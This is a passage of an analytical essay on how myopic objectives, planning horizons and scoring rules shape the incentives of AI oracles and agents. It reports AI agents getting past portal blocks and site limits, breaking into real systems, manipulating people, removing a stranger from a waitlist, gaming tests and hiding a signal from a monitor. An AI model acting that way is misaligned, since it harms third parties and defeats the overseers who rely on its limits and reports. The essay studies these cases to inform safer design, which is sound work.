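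The incentive to gain thinking time depends on the *best* use a model could make of it, and a model could ignore any time it doesn't need. A decline in accuracy therefore shows that current models use long deliberation badly, but more deliberation could still help a model that used it well. A model that could take a vote among its own long attempts would recover much of the loss. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a set of attempts.

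Distraction remains the clearest cause of decline. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking experiment on four tests. Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on all four, for every model, when misleading material was present, but on only two when it was absent, with higher accuracy on the other two. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer, reconsider, and reason at greater length to a wrong one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge between them, and that length alone does not improve results.

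### Who decides when to stop

In DeepSeek's training, the model normally ended its answer by producing an end marker, and the cap applied only when it didn't. In a third arrangement, outside code decides when the model stops. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their model with a well-known system of this kind, in which a program cuts off the reasoning when the budget runs out and inserts the word "Wait" if the model is about to finish early. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, largely because the program often cut off the other model mid-argument.

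Trained models therefore make better use of a budget, but staying within it is only a learned habit, as their errors of 20 to 40 per cent on unfamiliar subjects show. Outside code enforces the limit clumsily but reliably. Developers can use both, with a trained model that plans to finish in time and a program that stops it if it doesn't.

The Scientist AI could divide the work between a fast mode and a slower one. In the fast mode, its Predictor can give an immediate probability from one forward pass. Bengio and colleagues call this "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thought. The slower mode, "System 2", uses the Explainer's intermediate statements.

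Suppose the query is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the immediate answer is 60 per cent. The Explainer proposes a lemma, a smaller result that would help to prove the conjecture. The Predictor assigns the lemma a probability of 80 per cent. It assigns the conjecture 95 per cent if the lemma is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The combined answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. The system can then repeat the process with other sets of statements and average the results.

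The Explainer selects what to consider, and the Predictor supplies every probability. This guards against the wandering that Gema and colleagues saw, because an irrelevant statement should not change the Predictor's estimate. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the design's answers converge on the correct probability as computation increases. But that claim is about the limit, and the Explainer's statements could still lead a real Predictor with finite training to a wrong estimate.

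If the argument is right, more deliberation is valuable to this system too, so it matters who controls the amount. Bengio and colleagues have ordinary code outside the Predictor organise the calls. If that code fixes the number of sets in advance, an uncertain Predictor cannot extend its own deliberation. If the code continues until the estimates settle, the estimates influence how much computing the query gets, so the code also needs a hard limit.

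### Thinking longer and waiting longer

None of these experiments tested whether a system would wait. The answer to a competition problem does not change over time, so the models could benefit from more time only by using it to calculate. When the score depends on a later event, a system can benefit from waiting even if it calculates nothing.

Suppose a predictor is asked on Monday for the probability of rain on Saturday, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If it thinks the chance is 60 per cent, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By Friday, new weather data will have moved the chance to either 90 or 10 per cent, and the expected penalty will be 0.09 in both cases. A predictor that receives the new data can therefore lower its expected penalty by 0.15 by waiting until Friday to answer. If it can wait until Sunday,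 it can report what happened and incur no penalty.

By delaying, an oracle can also let the first part of its answer affect the world before it finishes. In one forum discussion, a writer argued that an oracle that cares only about its present prediction has no reason to get people to build a second, helpful machine, because the machine could help only with later predictions. A reader pointed out, and the writer conceded, that the oracle could begin its answer, wait until somebody had built the second machine and that machine had taken over the world, and then finish.

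The trick works because the query ends only when the oracle finishes answering, so everything it needs can happen within that one query. The oracle could plan from the start to predict an outcome that the second machine would bring about, without having to learn anything while it waits.

The reader also proposed delivering answers whole. If nobody sees any part of an answer until it is complete, the oracle cannot use the first half to persuade anyone to act while it is still working on the second. The reader thought this only a partial solution, since it relies on nobody ever looking at an unfinished answer. That is hard to ensure, because most chatbots display their text as they write it, and developers who want to catch bad behaviour early have good reason to read a model's reasoning before it finishes. A monitor that can read the reasoning and stop the run, but does nothing else with it,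 would be a reasonable compromise, though the monitor would still see unfinished work.

Whole delivery also doesn't stop the weather predictor from holding back a complete forecast until Sunday. To limit the wait, the operators need a deadline on an outside clock, with the worst possible score for a late answer. A predictor that keeps receiving data still does best to answer just before the deadline, so the deadline should fall when people need the forecast, and well before the event. Alternatively, the operators can freeze the system's information when the query begins. Waiting then brings no new data, so with whole delivery and no other way to affect the world, the system gains nothing by delaying.

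For a language model that can only write, a cap on length is also a rough cap on delay, because the model cannot pause between tokens. At 50 tokens a second, even DeepSeek's larger limit of 65,536 tokens runs out in about 22 minutes. But a model that can run commands on a computer can use a few tokens to make the machine sleep for a week, so it also needs a time limit. Some agents have changed their own time limits, so the limit has to be set where the model cannot change it.

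## Tools: many actions before one answer

A model that can run commands can do much more within a query than wait. Suppose somebody asks how much Australia spends on a particular medicine. A model with a web browser and a programming environment might search for the figure, open a government database, download a table, write a short program to add up its columns, notice that a year is missing, and look for it elsewhere. The user sees only one answer, but the model may take dozens of actions to produce it, and some of them affect other people's computers.

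The model starts in a situation s₀, takes an action a₀, reaches a new situation s₁, and so on until it delivers its answer and receives a single score. The search and the download receive no separate score. But if developers train the model as DeepSeek did, by comparing whole attempts and reinforcing everything in the better ones, the download gets as much credit as the final sentence.

A system can therefore be indifferent to future queries and still, at step 3 of the current one, have a stake in what it will be able to do at step 30.

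### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result about what far-sighted planning favours. They describe an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and leave open which states are rewarding. They ask how many of the possible ways of assigning rewards, or reward functions, would make a given action the best one. By their definition, a state gives an agent more power if the agent could do better from there, on average, across many reward functions.

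A small decision tree illustrates the argument. The agent can answer the medicine question from memory, or it can open the database first and then choose between three answers.

```
start --- answer from memory ------------- answer A
  |
  +------ open the database ---+---------- answer B
                               +---------- answer C
                               +---------- answer D
```

Only the final answer earns points. If the four answers are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, A, the answer from memory, is the best in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best answer is behind the database, so opening the database is the right first move three times out of four. If the scores are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, answering from memory earns 0.5 on average, while picking the best of the three answers behind the database earns 0.75.

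The proof relies on symmetry. If A wins under some scoring, swapping A's points with B's gives a scoring in which B wins and the database is the better first move. Every scoring that favours memory is therefore paired with one that favours the database, and the scorings in which C or D wins favour the database as well. The same reasoning works in larger environments whenever one branch contains a copy of everything in another branch and something more.

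Now suppose the agent is scored immediately after its first move and gives no weight to anything later. It compares only two states, "has given answer A" and "has the database open", and ignores the three answers behind the database. Each state has the higher score in half of all cases, so the two actions are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues express this as a discount rate of zero. A predictor that returns a probability from one forward pass is in this position, since it has no later step to keep options open for. At a discount rate of one, only the agent's final state matters, and optimal behaviour tends to lead towards the larger set of possible final states. A query with many internal steps and one final score resembles that case.

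The theorem's most quoted consequence is that such agents tend to avoid being switched off, because they can't reach any other state from shutdown. Within a query, this holds only until the agent delivers its answer. An interruption before then, such as at step 12, would rule out every answer it might have given.

Turner and colleagues wrote about reward functions, and the natural counterpart for an answering system is questions. An agent on the internet handles thousands of questions, each with a different best-scoring answer, but it can reach many of those answers through a working password or an open database. Training on a wide range of questions could therefore make getting access a general habit.

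One reason for caution is that the theorem counts every assignment of rewards equally, while real questions are not spread so evenly, since a model can answer many of them well from memory. The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

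The three-part test from earlier determines whether opening the database is worthwhile for any single question. Neither the test nor the theorem depends on whether the agent has permission to open it.

### What agents have taken

The medicine question is close to a real one. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent had to find information online about public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent from certain information, and that the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. It obtained internal file names and aggregate health statistics, the latter being the sort of information the question called for. OpenAI found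 no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI concluded that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident in September.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar conduct by several versions of its model Claude. One case resembles Minsky's machine on a small scale. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there, but only to finish its calculations.

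In other cases, models gained information. Claude Mythos 5 twice reached public records without paying the usual fee, once in a test and once while working for an Anthropic researcher. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had put on some of its web tools as a safeguard.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but it changed its training and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

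The case that drew the most attention, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, hardly fits this pattern. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form as a possible witness. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The task was badly specified, and the model gained no access, information or computing from it, so the case is not evidence that agents seek resources. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system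 marked the tip as spam.

The most serious intrusions occurred in security tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

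While working on a single puzzle, Claude Mythos 5 set out to reach its target by publishing a malicious package in a public software repository. It needed an account to publish, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to buy a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, although the money was several steps removed from the puzzle's answer. It no longer needed the money once it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

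The other three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet, although it carried on in most of Anthropic's re-runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it tried and failed to quit eight times before it looked for another way to finish and broke into a stranger's machine. Its repeated attempts to quit suggest that it did not value access for its own sake.

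Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. When it rebuilt a version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

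Mythos 5 has also tried to gain influence over people during a task. Scientific American reports that in a security challenge set by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on the model researched the volunteers who maintain a real software project, created false identities, and pressed one of them to approve malicious code. This happened long before any final answer, so a rule about how people should read the answer would not have prevented it.

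Agents have also done such things in ordinary use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant for a place in a full gym class. The assistant first exploited a flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber-security agency, pointed out that the assistant had done what he asked, but in a way that he had not approved and that the assistant could not undo.

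### Means to an answer and resources beyond it

We can tell a means from accumulation by asking whether the agent would still have a use for its gain once its score was final. The Medicare statistics, the university's server time and the stranger's place on the waiting list would have been useless to the agents at that point. Even the money Mythos 5 looked for was to pay for a phone number. These agents took what the task seemed to need, as the decision tree predicts for a planner whose horizon ends with the query.

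Cheating on the score is a separate issue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave recent models tasks in software development and AI research. Some of them altered the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the reference answer that METR used to check their work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). These actions raised the score without helping to complete the task. The models disavowed cheating when asked about it, so METR concluded that they understood what users wanted but did otherwise.

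The one reported case that looks like accumulation involves ROME, an agent built by researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that during training it diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks had requested or required. They considered this a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. If the account is right, the agent took computing power and used it for something that could not improve any answer, leaving less for its own training. A single-query objective gives no reason to do this, so the explanation must lie in what training happened to reinforce. The public account is too short to show what that was, or whether the agent had any use for the coins.

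The evidence that the other agents had no further goals is decent but not conclusive. Anthropic relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which it calls useful but imperfect. It also found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements did not always match its internal state, so the evidence is least reliable for the model that behaved worst. Developers also choose what to disclose, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may be much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not notice.

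For the stranger on the waiting list, of course, the distinction makes no difference.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both developers also attribute much of the trouble to operational mistakes and to problems so difficult, or even impossible, that the agents resorted to cheating. If no permitted branch of the tree leads to a good answer, only forbidden ones remain. A partial remedy is to give some points for reporting that the task can't be done. If that report earns 0.3 points, a workaround with a 20 per cent chance of success is no longer worthwhile. But an honest attempt with the same chance isn't worthwhile either, so the operators would lose some answers they wanted.

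### A sealed room

If the trouble comes from planning over many steps, designers can limit how far the planning reaches. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes one such design, an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its output and rewards it. The agent tries to maximise its reward only in the current episode, which ends before any information can leave the room.

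Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave the room and build it a bigger computer. Its rewards for the episode would be final by the time the door opened, so the new computer could not raise them. Outside resources therefore fail condition (a), that more of the resource must raise the expected score. The agent can still plan many steps ahead inside the room, but none of its plans can affect its score through the outside world.

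The proof shows that BoMAI becomes indifferent to outside power "in the limit", meaning after enough learning. Before then, it might wrongly predict that outside events affect its reward. The algorithm is also too computationally demanding to run as written, and its inventors suggest using its features in practical systems.

It is hard to give an agent useful tools while keeping it in a sealed room. A web search sends information out and brings an answer back within seconds, well before the episode ends. The operators could put stored copies of some web pages in the room, but the agent would have nothing more recent. They could also be wrong about whether the room is sealed. In Anthropic's security tests, the developers mistakenly believed the test environment was sealed and told the models so.

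### Withholding credit from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let the agent keep its tools and change what each action earns. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the later terms are future rewards, and γ is the discount rate. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops everything after the first term and adds an approval score:

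r₀ + A₀.

Here A₀ is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but the estimate must not depend on how things turn out. In the medicine example, downloading a table would earn points if it looked like a sensible step towards the answer, and would earn no more if the answer later scored well. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

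MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all.

They tested this in three settings, with the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward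 was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

The second setting was a loan decision. The model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little money she had left over. It almost never triggered the monitor, and its decisions were more accurate than is possible without knowing nationality. The MONA model was about as accurate as is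 possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

The monitor seems to have mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid them. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple grid world, where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned one point and each move subtracted 0.01, so a second box was worth up to 100 extra moves. Agents with a long enough planning horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both in. The MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the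 job well, but they still found horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

The condition that approval must not depend on outcomes proved essential. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based approval on whether that decision was right. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, and they point out that it removes an incentive without guaranteeing how the trained model will behave.

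MONA would change whether training reinforces some of the conduct described above. If a model breaks into a server and then gives the right answer, training on final scores reinforces the break-in. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who understood that step would not. But MONA can't prevent single-step hacks, which are undesired actions that earn immediate approval. In the programming test, for example, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output.

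The overseer must therefore judge each step well, and the agent has a strong incentive to make each step look good. Farquhar and colleagues note that asking the agent to explain its actions can make it easier for the agent to do this. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, one type that reads the model's reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

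## Answers that change their own score

The sealed-room agent BoMAI gains nothing from the outside world because its rewards are final before anything it writes can leave the room. Many useful questions can't be scored that early. If an oracle is asked whether a bank will fail within a year, nobody can score its forecast until the year is over. By then, thousands of depositors may have read it, and their reactions could change the score even though the query ended when the oracle answered.

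So even a perfectly myopic oracle can gain from influencing its readers, provided they see the answer before its score is final and their reaction can affect the score. This is possible when the oracle predicts whether a bank will survive, because the bank's survival depends partly on what people expect. It is also possible when a human judge sets the score, because the score is the judge's reaction to the answer. It isn't possible when a program checks a proof, because the verdict is the same whoever has read the proof, or when the oracle forecasts rain, because the forecast doesn't change the rain.

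Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, show the difference in a diagram of causes and effects. In ordinary training from examples, no arrow runs from the system's answer to the correct answer, but there is one if traders read a stock forecast before the market sets the price. In their example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction bankrupts the company, and the system gets a perfect score. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts once people read it.

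### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. If a trusted oracle forecasts failure, the depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. The oracle's penalty is the squared error, as in the rain example, with failure counting as 1.

| Forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected squared error |
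|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

Each forecast matches the true probability once people have read it. But the forecast of failure has only about a fifth of the other's expected error, so an oracle that optimizes only for this score does better by causing the run.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. An honest forecast of p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the rule also favours outcomes that are nearly certain. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), every strictly proper rule favours such outcomes.

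The oracle gains when its forecast makes the outcome more predictable, whether or not the bank fails. If a panic brought the bank down only 90 per cent of the time, the expected error would be 0.09 and the calm forecast would score better. If a forecast of 0.1 per cent reassured people enough to lower the risk to 0.1 per cent, its expected error would be about 0.001, better than either of the other forecasts. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a forecast that saves the bank from one that ruins it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubt that the most predictable futures would be good ones, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

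People may act on a forecast even when doing so leads to an outcome they all want to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the stock market, where shareholders would all prefer the price to rise, but anyone who hears that it will fall is still better off selling. Depositors who hear that there will be a bank run are in the same position. Where people can reject a future that looks bad, the predictor's incentive shifts towards predictable futures that merely look good to them.

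The forecast with the best score doesn't even have to be accurate. In an example from Hudson, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The best score goes to a forecast of exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. Nine in ten of these patients then die, and the expected squared error is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that would have triggered the extra care.

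Hudson notes that ordinary gradient training would keep moving back and forth across the threshold here instead of settling on 70 per cent. The incentive still applies to any system that finds the best-scoring forecast another way.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. This hiding, which they call an erasure, happens with some small probability. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. Otherwise, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down.

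The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. If erasures have probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected value of S(F, o) *given an erasure*. Since nobody reads the answer in that case, the answer can't affect F. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden.

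In the bank example, suppose depositors stay calm when they see no forecast. The bank then fails with probability 0.05 on the scored occasions, whatever the oracle writes. A forecast of 0.05 has an expected error of 0.0475, as before, but a forecast of 0.99 now has an expected error of 0.93. On all other occasions the reward is zero, even if the bank collapses. More influence over readers no longer raises the expected score, so it fails condition (a) of the three-part test.

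This depends on the oracle being unable to affect the random draw or the automatic scorer. If the score is a penalty, for instance, the oracle does better whenever no erasure happens, so it would have a reason to interfere with the draw if it could.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to

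0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast.

A company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erasures. Its error on erasures fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if its forecasts were not published. Once it had learned the baselines perfectly, every published forecast was too low by 30 per cent of the baseline.

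A forecast f for this company is self-consistent, meaning it would come true once published, if f = 4.2 + 0.6f. The only solution is 10.5. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 10.5, and publishing it would raise the company's profit by three-quarters.

### What the hidden answers cost

The gap between 6 and 7.8 is the scheme's most obvious drawback. People who want to know what will actually happen have to work out for themselves how much the forecast will change the outcome. For warnings, though, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when we ask about future risks, we want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. A regulator needs to know if the bank is likely to fail unless somebody steps in.

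The automatic scorer also needs an outcome to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. Long-range questions are worse because the score takes so long to arrive. An answer about how to secure a healthy climate in a hundred years can't be scored until then.

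The oracle learns only from erasures, but each one wastes an answer that somebody wanted. With a 1 per cent erasure rate, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 queries. Putting many questions into one query helps, because a single erasure then allows all of the answers to be scored.

Holtman describes a variant that avoids real erasures. The oracle plans its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. But the system never observes how people react to a blank screen, so Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen.

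A second oracle can spoil either version. Suppose that whenever the first oracle's answer is erased, the staff ask another one the same question and publish its answer. If the second oracle gives the true baseline of 6, the company makes 7.8, and 7.8 becomes the best answer for the first oracle. If the second oracle has a backup as well, it will answer 7.8 and the first will answer 8.88. The longer the chain of backups, the closer the first oracle's answer gets to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the scheme was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure.

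An organisation can easily follow that rule itself, but it is hard to enforce elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues worry that predictors elsewhere will try to work out what the hidden answer would have been. If people read those predictions, the first oracle's choice of answer still affects the world even though nobody saw it. They conclude that ignoring its own influence is probably not enough, and that a model should predict a world containing no powerful AI.

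They also consider asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. This works if the model knows that it isn't itself in the past, but it rules out most of the questions people want an oracle to answer.

### Setting two predictors against each other

Another approach is to ask for a forecast under each possible response. A central bank could ask how likely a troubled bank is to fail with and without a loan from the central bank. Readers affect the outcome through their response, so a forecast that takes the response as given has no further effect through it.

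But the predictor has a new incentive, because its forecasts now influence which response people choose. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome half the time and another only a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest about both, people choose the better action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the better action would succeed only 20 per cent of the time but is honest about the worse one, people choose the worse one, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody tries the better action, so the lie goes undetected. Hudson, who works through the same example with a logarithmic score, cites a 2010 proof that no scoring rule for a single predictor can guarantee that people will choose the action they would most prefer, unless the rule itself favours some outcomes over others.

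Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each one its own accuracy score minus the other's:

score of A = s(A's forecast) − s(B's forecast).

Steering people towards a more predictable action raises both predictors' accuracy scores by the same amount, so the difference between the scores doesn't change. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival.

Hudson proves that this is enough, provided that people judge each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Suppose both predictors give the better action a 20 per cent chance of success, when the true figure is 50 per cent. If one switches to the true figure, people choose that action, and the honest predictor has an expected error of 0.25 against its rival's 0.34, so it gains 0.09. Now suppose both give the worse action a 60 per cent chance, when the true figure is 25 per cent. If one corrects its forecast,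 the decision doesn't change, because people still use the rival's higher figure, and the honest predictor gains about 0.12. Neither case is an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither predictor could do better by changing its forecasts alone. In every equilibrium, people choose the action they would have chosen if they had known the truth. The predictors also can't both profit by agreeing to give false forecasts, since their scores always add up to zero.

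Another theorem in the paper shows that only zero-sum scores of this kind achieve the result without favouring some outcomes. Hudson infers that developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

The experiments used an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson deliberately gave the models an incentive to manipulate the decision by letting the training signal include each forecast's effect on it. Models trained with an ordinary accuracy score became very accurate about whichever action they got the decision-maker to choose, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a further test, on models that had already learned to manipulate, one version of zero-sum training removed the behaviour faster and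 more completely than just removing the reward for it.

The theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson lists the case where they have different information as an open problem. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what the diner orders there. In the banking case, the central bank would have to keep the forecasts private, because a run by depositors isn't one of the actions it chooses between.

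### Letting outside code choose the forecast

The Scientist AI keeps a single predictor and makes the choice outside it. Bengio and colleagues have its Predictor treat the published forecast as an intervention, an event that somebody causes from outside. A forecast of failure would normally be evidence that the bank was already weak, but the Predictor ignores that evidence and revises only its estimates of what happens after publication.

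The Predictor can then answer questions of the form "how likely is failure if we publish q?" A forecast is self-consistent if

q = Q(failure | context, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. In the bank example both 0.05 and 0.99 satisfy the equation. The Predictor doesn't choose between them, and because of its consequence-invariant training it should have no stake in the choice. Ordinary code outside the Predictor makes the selection by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. That rule selects 0.05.

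The rule matters because, if the programmers told the code to pick the self-consistent forecast with the smallest expected error, it would pick 0.99 and start the run. The design still leaves a choice between futures, but that choice is made in a few lines of code that somebody can read.

When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to publish one that is as close to self-consistent as possible. In Hudson's intensive-care unit, this would be 70 per cent, which misses the resulting death rate by 20 points. It is also the forecast that leaves patients without the extra care. The table compares the designs on all three examples, assuming that patients get no extra care if the staff see no forecast.

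| Example | Oracle with a score for accuracy after publication | Counterfactual oracle | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 99%, and the bank almost certainly fails | 5%, and it probably survives | 5% or 99%, as the outside code decides |
| Company with a baseline of 6 | 10.5, and the profit is 10.5 | 6, and the profit is 7.8 | 10.5, and the profit is 10.5 |
| Intensive-care patient | 70%, no extra care, and 90% die | 90%, extra care, and 20% die | None exists, and the closest is 70% |

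In the hospital case, the counterfactual oracle gives the least accurate forecast and saves the most patients. Requiring self-consistency makes sense if people want to know what will happen, but works poorly if they want a warning. A separate check in the Scientist AI withholds any forecast that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above its level when the system gives no forecast. This check wouldn't help here, because these patients do just as badly without a forecast.

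### When the reader is the judge

None of these designs carries over easily to questions that no later event will settle, such as whether an essay is good or an argument is sound. Somebody has to read the answer to score it, so an erased answer can't be scored. The oracle can also change its score just by changing that reader's mind, without changing anything in the outside world.

Developers have trained models on human judgement for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model trains to score well with the second. Suppose an answer is right with probability c, and judges approve right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The expected approval is

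c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Raising c by one percentage point adds a − b points of approval, while raising b by one point adds 1 − c. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time (c), and judges approve 80 per cent of right answers (a) and 45 per cent of wrong ones (b), an extra point of correctness adds 0.35 points of approval and an extra point of persuasiveness adds 0.40. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the extra point of persuasiveness adds only 0.10. Approval therefore rewards both, and which of them training improves depends on how much approval each adds and how easily the model can get better at it.

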